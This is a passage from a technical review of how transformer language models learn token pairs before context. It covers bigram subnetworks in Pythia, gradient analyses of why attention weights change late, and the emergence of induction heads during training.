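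The embeddings are not enough by themselves. Joined directly, as in a zero-layer transformer, they reached only 0.628 in Pythia 1B, and part of that may reflect only word frequency, which is built into bigram surprisal. Elhage and colleagues had predicted something like this, because in a model with more layers, other components supply part of the pair scores and the direct path only has to supply the rest. The last row shows that a single linear map between the embeddings closes most of the gap in Pythia 1B, but not in Pythia 160M. The layers in Pythia 1B therefore mostly have to turn and rescale the vectors.

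The test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it had no penalty for keeping weights. Each mask retained about half the network, or some 400 million weights in Pythia 1B. Keeping that many random weights leaves a lot of freedom to produce a given function, but this does not show that a random network also contains a good subnetwork of 1.4 million weights. A fairer comparison would search the random layers with λ = 100.

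Chang and Bergen ran two more experiments to answer the objection. In one, they removed the bigram subnetwork from the full model and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens. The model then produced one frequent token over and over. Removing a random set of the same number of weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

In the other search, the researchers trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of bigram predictions. When these masks could keep only a few weights, the pruned models resembled a bigram model more than the full model. The two searches also chose many of the same weights. In Pythia 1B, the overlap was 15.3 times what chance would give. The pruned network contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork while using only 0.93% of the maskable weights. Removing such a pruned network did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork,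 although the pruned network was slightly larger.

These results make luck an unlikely explanation, because the search picks out weights that the full model depends on. The results are weaker evidence that those weights deal specifically with token pairs. If the first layer prepares vectors that every later layer relies on, removing it would ruin all predictions, whatever they are based on. Chang and Bergen say that removing a necessary circuit should ideally remove one behaviour and leave the rest intact, but the ablated models lost the other behaviours too.

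Chang and Bergen do not claim that a trained model first makes a bigram prediction and later revises it. Researchers often test for such a hidden prediction by fitting a linear map from an early layer to the output. But in Pythia 1B, a linear map gets close to bigram predictions from the raw embeddings, before the first layer, so a positive result would be weak evidence that the model makes such a prediction.

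### The subnetwork is at its best after the bigram stage

Chang and Bergen repeated the search on 16 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and on 21 checkpoints of a retrained GPT-2. For each checkpoint, they fitted a curve to the results to estimate the correlation that a given number of weights could reach.

In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork peaked near step 4,000, after about 8 billion tokens, or 3% of the run. This was more than 2,000 steps after the full model's output peaked. The other two models had a similar delay of over 1,000 steps. Chang and Bergen conclude that models keep learning bigrams after their output has shifted to wider context.

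The subnetwork then lasts until the end of training but takes more weights to extract. With 500,000 weights, its correlation with bigram surprisal fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, so the share of the variation it fails to capture rose from about 10% to about 16%. The subnetwork also spread over more layers. Chang and Bergen suspect that later training partly reuses the bigram weights for subtler predictions.

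The peak may also come late because the search uses each checkpoint's own embeddings. Trained embeddings made even random layers usable, so the correlation could keep rising after the bigram stage just because the embeddings were still improving. The timing of the peak would then partly reflect the development of the embeddings rather than that of the first MLP. Combining one checkpoint's layers with another's embeddings would separate the two effects, much as He and colleagues did for verb agreement when they swapped in a later unembedding.

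### Evidence for other layers

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found the components that handle token pairs spread much more widely. They studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron in an OPT model's MLP is either off, with a value of exactly zero, or on, which makes it easy to list the tokens that switch it on. Voita and her colleagues defined a token detector as a neuron that responds to one to five tokens, switches on at least 95% of the time when they occur, and rarely switches on otherwise.

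The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly handled tokens that the layers below had not covered. When a detector switches on, it adds a fixed direction to the residual stream that raises the scores of possible next tokens, such as "patterns" and "conditions" after "weather". More than 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the token that triggers them, which helps replace the current token with a prediction of the next one.

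Chang and Bergen describe these neurons as lying across all layers and contrast them with the early change in their own models. But Voita and colleagues place them in the first half of the network, so the disagreement is between one layer and half the layers. Model size may explain some of the difference, since detectors are more common in larger models and the largest OPT model has about 66 times as many parameters as Pythia 1B. The methods also differ. A mask search that penalizes every weight it keeps will drop a second mechanism if the first is good enough, whereas Voita and colleagues counted every neuron that met their definition. They did not remove the detectors to test whether bigram predictions got worse, and they looked for detectors only in fully trained models, so their results do not show when the detectors formed. Michaelov and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that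 transformers still compute n-gram probabilities internally.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, also trace word pairs to MLPs, though not especially to the first one. They reduced MLP matrices in Pythia 1B to their strongest components. After "Madrid is located in", the intact model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. With the reduced matrices, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. The weaker components had apparently been raising the probability of "the", which commonly follows "in". Earlier work with this technique got its best results by applying it to MLPs in fairly deep layers.

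They also trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by one fixed token and half the time by a target that varied between sequences. They froze the embeddings at their random starting values, so the model had to store the fixed pair in its layers. When they removed the second layer's MLP, the model stopped predicting the fixed token and gave the varying target a probability of about 0.98. In a version with no MLPs, an attention matrix stored the pair. Where a model stores token pairs therefore depends partly on which components are available.

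In the same study, Pythia 1B starts predicting "the" after "to" and "in" at about step 10. That is probably too early to count as knowledge of token pairs, because "the" is the most common word and a model that has learned only word frequencies would predict it everywhere.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found changes in the pair table very late in training. They read token pairs from the weights of OLMo-7B, without running it on any text, by following the direct path from embedding to unembedding and the paths through a single MLP. At first the highest-scoring pairs were nonsense, such as "ICU" followed by "irling". The top ten settled only around step 200,000 of 555,000, although the loss had improved little since step 50,000. The score for "at least" rose early and then fell, while the score for "make sure" was still rising at the end. Several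 MLPs at different depths were specialized. The third one in OLMo-7B, for instance, promoted the ending "-ing" after the current token.

These dates are consistent with a peak at step 4,000, because the two methods measure different things. Chang and Bergen's search measures how well any suitable set of weights can predict pairs in ordinary text. A list of the highest-scoring pairs depends on a few extreme entries, and Turner and colleagues found that such entries can be interference. The direct path also has to keep adjusting as other components take over some of the pairs. But Chen, Xu and colleagues also added up the probability that the extracted table gives to the 1,000 most common pairs in real text, a measure that depends much less on stray entries. This total also kept growing gradually, so at least part of the late change in OLMo-7B was real learning about common pairs.

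## Why do token pairs come before context?

A network can start learning token pairs on the first training step, before its other parts are useful. It can't learn to use earlier tokens that soon, because which tokens it attends to doesn't affect its predictions until it can add information from them to the residual stream and convert the result into scores for the next token. Both facts follow from the gradient of the loss at the start of training.

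### The first training step

Suppose that a model has a separate score s(i, j) for every ordered pair of tokens, where i is the current token and j is a possible next one. This is a zero-layer transformer whose vectors are so wide that pairs don't have to share numbers. Wherever i occurs, raising s(i, j) lowers the loss if j comes next and increases it otherwise. Averaged over the text, the slope of the loss is

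slope for s(i, j) = P(i) · [p(j | i) − P(j | i)]

Here P(i) is the share of tokens in the text that are i, P(j | i) is how often j follows i, and p(j | i) is the probability the model gives to j. Gradient descent, the basic optimisation method, moves each score against its slope by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. If all scores start at zero and the vocabulary has V tokens, every p(j | i) is 1/V, so the first step is

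change in s(i, j) = η · [P(i)P(j | i) − P(i)/V]

The product P(i)P(j | i) is the share of all adjacent pairs that consist of i followed by j. The term P(i)/V is the share this pair would have if every token were equally likely to follow i. A single step therefore stores a table of pair frequencies in the model, shifted so that each row sums to zero.

In the toy text "the cat sat the cat ran", V is 4. "The" makes up a third of the text and "cat" always follows it, so the value for "cat" after "the" increases by (1/3 − 1/12)η = 0.25η, where η is the learning rate. "Sat" follows "cat" half the time, so its value after "cat" increases by (1/6 − 1/12)η = η/12. The table shows all the changes as multiples of η.

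| Current token | the | cat | sat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.083 | +0.250 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| cat | −0.083 | −0.083 | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| sat | +0.125 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| ran | +0.125 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

After one step, the highest score in each row already belongs to the right token, or to the two right tokens for "cat". Further steps widen the gaps between scores, and the slope shrinks to zero as the model's probabilities approach the bigram probabilities.

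Word frequency might come even earlier, because its signal combines all the entries in a column. Each column adds up to P(j) − 1/V, which depends only on how common the next token is. If part of a model adds the same amount to a token's score in every context, the slope for that amount is the sum of the token's column. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of a text, "of" makes up 2.5%, and a fifth of the occurrences of "of" are followed by "the". With a large vocabulary, the shared score for "the" then gains about 0.05η in the first step, while the score for "the" after "of" gains about 0.005η.

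The factor P(i) also makes pairs that begin with a common token faster to learn. "The" follows "sat" as reliably as "cat" follows "the", but it gains only half as much because "sat" is half as common. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyze this effect in a bigram model trained with squared error instead of surprisal. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the row for token i by 1 − ηP(i), where η is the learning rate. On the toy text with a learning rate of 3, the rows for "the" and "cat" would be exactly right after one step, while the rows for the two verbs would still have half their error. In natural text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the model would learn the row for the 1,000th word about 1,000 times more slowly than the row for the first.

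This handicap is smaller in practice. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Kunstner and Bach analyse a simpler stand-in for Adam called sign descent, which uses only the sign of the slope and moves every weight by the same amount. On the toy text, sign descent would give "the" after "sat" the same first step as "cat" after "the". For text with natural word frequencies, the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size under gradient descent, but only with its square root under sign descent. They estimate that this makes sign descent about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. Measurements on web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens matched the predicted growth.

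### Why attention has to wait

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, carry out the same kind of calculation for transformers with attention. Their model has no MLPs and no separate embedding. Each token enters as a row of zeros with a single 1, and with one layer the model computes

scores = (current token + Σ attention · earlier token · value matrix) · output matrix

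The output matrix contains the pair scores from the calculation above. The value matrix determines what a head writes. An attention matrix and a set of position weights together determine where the head reads.

If all of these start at zero, only the output matrix can change in the first step. The slope for the value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, because what the head writes cannot affect a score while the output matrix is zero. The slope for the attention matrix contains both the output and value matrices as factors, because where a head reads makes no difference while it writes nothing. The value matrix therefore starts to change at step 2, and the attention matrix and position weights at step 3.

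How far each matrix moves follows from the same dependence. In the theorem, each matrix is approximately a coefficient times a fixed table of text statistics. The coefficients for a learning rate of 0.01 are:

| Steps taken | Output | Value | Attention and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0006 | 0.00000011 |
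| 5 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00000035 |

Each step adds 0.01 to the output coefficient, 0.01 times the previous output coefficient to the value coefficient, and 0.01 times the product of the previous output and value coefficients to the attention coefficient. The output matrix thus grows with the first power of the learning rate, the value matrix with the second, and the attention matrix with the fourth. Halving the learning rate would halve the output coefficient after five steps but divide the attention coefficient by 16.

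While the attention and position weights are close to zero, a head averages all earlier positions equally. In the toy text, this average barely helps predict whether "sat" or "ran" follows "cat", because over a long text it contains nearly equal amounts of both verbs, whichever came last. The loss would therefore stay close to the bigram minimum of 0.33 bits until the attention or position weights grew.

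In the theory, the model learns token pairs first, then learns from an average of earlier tokens that ignores their order, and only then from particular positions. This fits the finding by Choshen and colleagues that their network resembled its order-blind version early in training. Trigram prediction doesn't come directly after token pairs because the model has to identify the token just before the current one, and the position weights it needs for this are among the last to change.

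Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show in a different setting that the order of the updates can determine whether a model learns at all. Their task is to decide whether a string of symbols contains a particular target symbol. The model has one attention head and one output weight per symbol. They prove that if the attention weights take a single gradient step first, there is always some target for which no later choice of output weights solves the task. Taking one output step, then one attention step, and then training the output weights to the end does solve it. When attention goes first, its step relies on output weights that contain no information about the target, so it can't reliably learn which symbol to attend to. The output-first schedule also did best in most of the other tasks they tried.

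The theorem of Im and colleagues applies only to a very short period of training. With one layer, a context of 100 tokens and a learning rate of 0.01, it covers six steps. It also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset instead of a batch. The starting weights can be random instead of zero, but in this example their standard deviation must be at most 0.00000001 divided by the vocabulary size, which is far smaller than normal.

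Even within the six steps, the theorem guarantees less about the attention weights than about the other weights. After five steps, the guaranteed limit on the error in the attention matrix is about 0.0002, more than 500 times the coefficient of 0.00000035. So the theorem proves that the attention weights start late and stay small, but only measurements can show that they have the predicted pattern.

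Sign descent ignores the size of a slope, so from step 3 on it would move the attention weights as far per step as all the others. The two-step wait would remain, but the gap between 0.05 and 0.00000035 would disappear. With ordinary random starting weights, no slope is exactly zero, so the wait would disappear too. But the early signal to the attention weights would still pass through output and value matrices that are mostly noise, so it would probably carry little information about which tokens are worth reading. For models trained with Adam, this dependence on the other weights is therefore a better explanation than the powers of the learning rate.

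### Three tables of text statistics

The patterns Im and colleagues predict for the weights are all combinations of three tables, which they call mappings. They illustrate the mappings with examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, chosen from the 30 strongest entries for a word.

The bigram mapping is the table from the first training step. In TinyStories, the row for "red" has high entries for "ball", "truck" and "apples".

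The interchangeability mapping gives two words a high score if they tend to follow the same words. For words j and k, it adds up a product over every possible previous word i:

interchangeability(j, k) = Σ bigram(i, j) · bigram(i, k)

On the toy text, "sat" and "ran" score 0.017 because both follow "cat", and every other pair of different words has a negative score. In TinyStories, the mapping matches "they" with "she" and "he", and "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". Since "happy" and "sad" are opposites, the mapping evidently records that words fit the same slot in a sentence, not that they mean the same thing. Common words also get higher scores than rare ones.

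The context mapping records how often one word appears anywhere before another. For "fish", the strongest entries include "pond", "lake", "water" and "boat". None of these has to be next to "fish", and the mapping doesn't record their order.

The output matrix starts as the bigram mapping alone. The value matrix combines the context and bigram mappings. Multiplying it by the output matrix gives a table that links each earlier word to possible next words. For example, "pond" earlier in the text raises the scores of "fish" and of words that can appear in the same positions as "fish".

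The attention matrix builds on that table. For each current word and each earlier word, it records how much the earlier word would have helped predict the next word, on average over the text. The calculation uses the current value and output matrices, so attention first grows towards words that the other weights can already use. In a model with several layers, the theorem predicts that every layer starts with the same pattern and that differences develop later.

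### Tests on a small model and on Pythia

To compare the predicted patterns with real weights, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer, attention-only model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They measured the cosine similarity between each trained matrix and its prediction. The similarity is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

With a learning rate of 0.005, every cosine stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), or 3,200 steps, although the theorem covers only the first five steps in this setting. Each update used a batch of 2,048 sequences, which suggests that the match doesn't depend on updating on the whole dataset at once. In a version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces, the cosines stayed above 0.997 over 10 epochs.

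They then raised the learning rate to 0.05 to see what happens as a model learns more. All cosines were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 epochs, the loss fell from 8.00 nats, the loss of an even guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35 nats, or about 210 words. The model was therefore still at an early stage of learning.

Cosine similarity ignores size, so these results support the predicted patterns but not the predicted growth rates. In another experiment, which does bear on size, the researchers took the model trained at the higher learning rate, removed the predicted pattern from one matrix at a time, and measured the loss again.

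| Pattern removed from | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5.35 |
| attention matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| output matrix | 8.29 |

The ranking agrees with the theory. Removing the attention pattern makes almost no difference, so at this stage the model depends on the output of its attention heads but hardly on which tokens they attend to. The figure for the output matrix is less informative, because every prediction passes through that matrix, whether or not it uses context.

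The same comparison isn't possible in Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs, many heads per layer and vectors with far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. Im and colleagues instead fed it each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded the vector after each layer. They calculated how similar the tokens' vectors were to one another and compared these similarities with those the theory predicts from 100,000 web texts. They made a similar comparison for each layer's attention weights, using the vectors entering that layer.

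Early in training, the vectors closely matched the theory in every layer, and the attention weights did in every layer but the first. The match later weakened, starting in the early layers. Individual attention heads also began to differ from one another, first in the middle of the network. Results for the predictions were similar on a second collection of web text.

Removing the MLP's contribution to the vectors made little difference except in the first layer. There, the MLP seems to produce the predicted structure itself, which fits the evidence that much of the processing of token pairs happens in the first MLP. A theory without MLPs can't explain why that layer differs from the others.

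The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the TinyStories one. Tokens can have similar vectors because they are equally common or belong to the same part of speech, and other theories of early learning would also predict such similarities. Since the test gave the model only one token at a time, it also can't show when the model began to use context. But Pythia's developers trained it with Adam and ordinary starting weights, so the result suggests that the predicted patterns are not limited to plain gradient descent from near-zero weights.

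The theorem also can't fully explain the order, because Michaelov and colleagues found the same n-gram stages in Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention matrix of this kind. A more general form of the argument may still apply to them. If information has to pass through several small weights in a row, the slope for each weight is multiplied by all the others, so these weights change slowly at first.

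### How embeddings take up context

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) develops this more general argument for embeddings, which the model of Im and colleagues lacks. It describes a token by a series of statistics. The first and simplest is the distribution of correct answers when the token is present, which in next-token prediction is the token's row in the bigram table. The second also accounts for one other token in the context, the third for two, and so on.

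They begin with a network that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens, applies a curved function and multiplies by an unembedding. For two tokens a and b and the function z + z², each number in the embedding of a has the slope

[1 + 2 · (embedding of a + embedding of b)] · (unembedding of the correct answer)

up to a minus sign, and leaving out a part that depends on the model's own prediction. The 1 is the same whatever b is, so it can only teach the embedding which answers go with a. The term with b brings in combinations of a and b. If the numbers in the embeddings are around 0.01, that term is about 0.02, a fiftieth of the size of the 1.

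Each additional context token multiplies a statistic's influence by another small factor. Yao and colleagues prove that when the starting weights are small, the influence of a statistic with m context tokens shrinks with the m-th power of the starting scale. Statistics with more context lose this disadvantage as the embeddings grow during training. The simpler statistics may remain influential, so several kinds can shape the embeddings together.

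They tested this account by having such networks add numbers and output only the remainder after division. They set up the task so that knowing only some of the inputs gives no information about the answer. The curved function was a single power, z^K. Networks could add two, three or four numbers only if K was at least the number of inputs. The theory predicts this because a lower power never multiplies all the inputs together.

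In a full transformer, training through the direct path from embedding to unembedding pulls a token's embedding towards the unembedding vectors of the tokens that follow it, with a strength proportional to the token's frequency. The MLPs can add only pair statistics at first, because their input consists almost entirely of the current token's embedding. They start to add statistics beyond pairs once the attention heads write vectors comparable in size to that embedding. This would help explain why Chang and Bergen could extract good bigram predictions from trained embeddings even when the layers between embedding and unembedding were random.

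Yao and colleagues also tracked the embeddings of a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters as it trained with AdamW on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. For the 200 most common tokens, they checked whether tokens with similar next-token distributions also had similar embeddings. The correlation between the two similarities rose quickly from near zero, peaked early and then fell to a stable level above zero. The embeddings therefore reflected pair statistics most strongly early in training and continued to reflect them, though more weakly, afterwards.

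The evidence that richer statistics then take over is less clear. The researchers fitted a simple model to predict the similarities between embeddings from statistics that include one earlier token, and tested it on tokens left out of the fitting. Its error soon became small and stayed small. But these richer statistics contain the next-token distribution, so they could fit early embeddings even if the embeddings reflected only pairs. The researchers also refitted the model at each checkpoint, while the comparison with next-token distributions had no parameters to fit. The embeddings' match with next-token distributions declines after an early peak, which shows that something other than pair statistics increasingly shapes them, but not that it is specifically the statistics with one more token. A single run also can't show that small starting weights cause the order.

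A last set of experiments shows that learning simple statistics first can slow a network down when those statistics don't help predict the answer. Yao and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after division by M. If M divides 20, every first number leads to every remainder equally often, so one number alone gives no information about the answer. For M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, the networks needed thousands of epochs to reach 95% accuracy on the training examples. For the other values tested, where a single number gives a little information, they typically needed a few hundred.

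In another task of this kind, networks with fixed random embeddings initially learned faster than networks with trainable embeddings. The early updates pulled all the number embeddings in the same direction, which made the numbers harder to tell apart. Simple statistics therefore shape the embeddings first even when those statistics are useless for the task, as expected if the size of the slopes determines the order.

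## When do attention heads start to use earlier tokens?

Attention heads start to use earlier tokens soon after the token-pair stage, usually within the first few percent of training. The most studied result of this change is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

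Suppose a model reads the name "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". The pair "urs ley" is rare in general, so a bigram table is little help. But once the name has appeared in the text, the model can predict "ley" the next time it reaches "urs".

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that position.

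The first of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at the first "ley" then contains both the current token, "ley", and the previous one, "urs".

The second head, called the induction head, is in a later layer. At the second "urs", its query matches keys that record "urs" as the previous token. The first "ley" has such a key, so the head attends to that token and copies it, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

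Without the previous-token head, the key at the first "ley" would depend only on "ley" and its position, not on the "urs" before it. The induction head could still attend to the first "urs", but copying from there would predict "urs" again. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output, so in practice the circuit needs at least two layers.

The induction circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean (*What Survives the Reset*, 2026), so researchers can test for it by giving the model the same random sequence of tokens twice. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. In *What Survives the Reset*, a head would score about 0.008 by chance and counts as an induction head if it scores above 0.3.

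Unlike a stored table of pairs, an induction circuit can complete pairs that never occurred in training. But it would not help with the toy text, because copying earlier continuations of "cat" gives the same even split between "sat" and "ran" as the bigram table. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the circuit can also smooth the counts of earlier continuations, much as classical n-gram models do.

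### An abrupt change in in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first traced the circuit through training. They analysed 34 transformers and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A model that uses context well should have a much lower loss at the 500th token.

In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training regardless of model size. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

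Predictions for single words changed as expected from induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The shared timing does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that the layers might have started to work together in some more general way, which then produced induction heads and other uses of context at once. To test the connection, they changed the design of the keys. In the new version, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

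new key at position j = a · (key at j) + (1 − a) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. The key at "ley" can now contain part of the key for "urs", so when "urs" appears again, a single head can attend to "ley" and predict it. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why such a test adds evidence beyond an ablation. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability arose because the head formed. The modified keys don't completely isolate the effect of induction heads either, because they would also help any other mechanism that needs information about the previous token.

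In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this ablation on their largest models, and they had only 15 checkpoints of each. Their broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, therefore has much weaker support than the timing of the change.

### A two-layer model, stage by stage

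Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked one small model as it progressed from learning token pairs to forming the induction circuit. The model had two layers, no MLPs, 3.36 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps.

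To divide training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for, they used the local learning coefficient (LLC). It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^LLC

If the loss grows with the square of a single weight's distance from its best value, the range of acceptable values is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the weight adds 1/2 to the LLC. If the loss grows with the fourth power, the weight adds only 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. In simple cases, the contributions of separate weights add up. A high LLC therefore means that many weights need precise values, and researchers often treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

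In a real network, nobody can calculate this volume directly. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the weights wander a short way from each checkpoint, using noisy training steps with a pull back towards the start:

LLC estimate = constant · (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

If the loss barely rises, the solution is simple in this sense. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model has not reached. The estimates were stable anyway, but no theory yet explains why.

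They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever it became flat. They then used separate tests of the model's predictions and attention heads to find what changed in each period.

| Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | 92 million | Bigram predictions |
| 900 to 6,500 | 666 million | Use of position, common n-grams |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | 870 million | Previous-token heads strengthen |
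| 8,500 to 17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

The model's predictions were closest to the bigram table around step 900, when their cross-entropy with the table was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Until then, setting the position embedding (the vectors that encode where each token stands) to zero barely changed the loss. This fits the theory of Im and colleagues, in which position weights are among the last to change. The model could still have used context before step 900 in a way that ignores word order.

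From step 900 on, the model needed its position embedding, and its loss on common runs of three and four tokens fell sharply compared with its loss on other text. Hoogland and colleagues took these runs from the vocabulary of GPT-2, whose tokens are mostly words and parts of words. The small model had only 5,000 tokens, so it had to split "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". The n-gram test therefore largely measured how well the model completed common words.

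The induction circuit also began to form in this period. Its future heads started to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream before their attention patterns clearly showed their later roles. Some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token.

After step 6,500, the previous-token scores of two first-layer heads rose. From step 8,500, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads also rose, and in-context learning improved. This order is expected if the second-layer heads depend on the first-layer heads. The LLC fell while the previous-token heads strengthened, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect, but Hoogland and colleagues could not identify how.

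### Are these separate stages?

Each period contains several overlapping changes, so dividing training into periods may make it look more orderly than it is. A simpler explanation of the stages doesn't require any special geometry of the loss. An ability that depends on several components improves little until the first of them is in place, then improves quickly, and then levels off. N-grams depend on position information, and induction depends on previous-token heads, so a series of these curves would look like stages. All of this evidence comes from a tiny model.

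Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random seeds. The first four stages appeared in the LLC curve every time, and in three of the runs the last period split further. The order is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular seed. But this comparison uses the loss and LLC curves, which are less direct evidence that the same heads and skills developed in each run.

A one-layer version of the model also made its best bigram predictions at step 900, then began to use position and learn common n-grams. The switch away from token pairs therefore does not depend on a second layer. Step 900 was the first boundary in the two-layer model's LLC curve, but the second in the one-layer model's, after an unexplained fall in the LLC between steps 400 and 900. The direct tests of behaviour are therefore a better guide to what the model had learned than the number of boundaries in the LLC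 curve.

The extra runs used the same small vocabulary. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the end of the bigram stage easier to see, because each token pair appears more often when the vocabulary is small. They do not claim that other transformers must develop in these stages.

### Heads that store phrases

Attention does more than induction, even in this small model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate LLC for each head by varying only that head's weights. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched what the heads did at the end of training.

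Six of the eight second-layer heads mainly predicted multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, here usually three or four, that may have gaps. Multigrams include ordinary n-grams and skip-trigrams like "keep … in mind". Heads with a higher LLC tended to memorise more multigrams, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had a lower LLC.

"Multigram head" is partly a leftover category, because it includes every head that did not fit another type. But removing these heads hurt multigram prediction especially, so the name has some basis.

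To track how much each head had learned about simple phrases, Wang and colleagues also estimated its LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only phrases that need no interaction between layers. Relative to the estimates on ordinary text, these estimates started to fall for the first-layer multigram heads between steps 6,500 and 8,500. For the second-layer heads, they rose at first and later fell less. They conclude that both layers at first memorise simple phrases independently, and that the first-layer heads later lose some of those phrases and instead supply information to the second layer, which handles more complex ones.

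Wang and colleagues tested this with a second-layer head that helps predict closing brackets. Blocking information from the first-layer multigram heads began to increase the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, at about the time they had predicted. At the end of training, blocking made little difference for a single pair of parentheses. This is more direct evidence than the LLC estimates. Nobody knows the true LLC values in a transformer, so Wang and colleagues rely on the ranking of the heads rather than the exact numbers.

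### Dates from three larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Each test sequence contained random tokens in which a pair A B occurred once and A occurred again later. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Heads with a selectivity of at least 50 counted as induction heads.

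The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model met each condition, in billions of training tokens.

| Event | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint examined | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Two-thirds of the final induction heads | 6 | 10 | 41 |
| Half of all heads are attention sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

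Two-thirds of the final induction heads were in place after 0.3% to 2% of training. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the final sets contain only three or four heads. Some other heads that were strong induction heads early in training later lost that role.

These dates are upper limits. OLMoE already had induction heads at its earliest available checkpoint, so they could have formed long before. For Pythia, Xu's main series jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, but a separate check of measurement noise included step 1,000, where the strongest head already had a selectivity of 125. At step 512, the head that would end up strongest had reached only 3.9. Induction heads in Pythia 1B therefore probably formed between steps 512 and 1,000, after roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia models on bigram text was already rising by then,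 so both results show a shift away from token pairs before step 1,000.

As in the two-layer model, preparation began before the induction pattern appeared. After half a billion tokens, the head that would become Pythia's strongest induction head did not yet attend in that pattern, but its output already varied in about ten times as many directions as before.

Xu cannot show whether previous-token heads formed before induction heads in these models. The study counted previous-token heads as formed once a model had 30 of them, but induction heads once it had only three. A model could have enough previous-token heads for the circuit long before it has 30.

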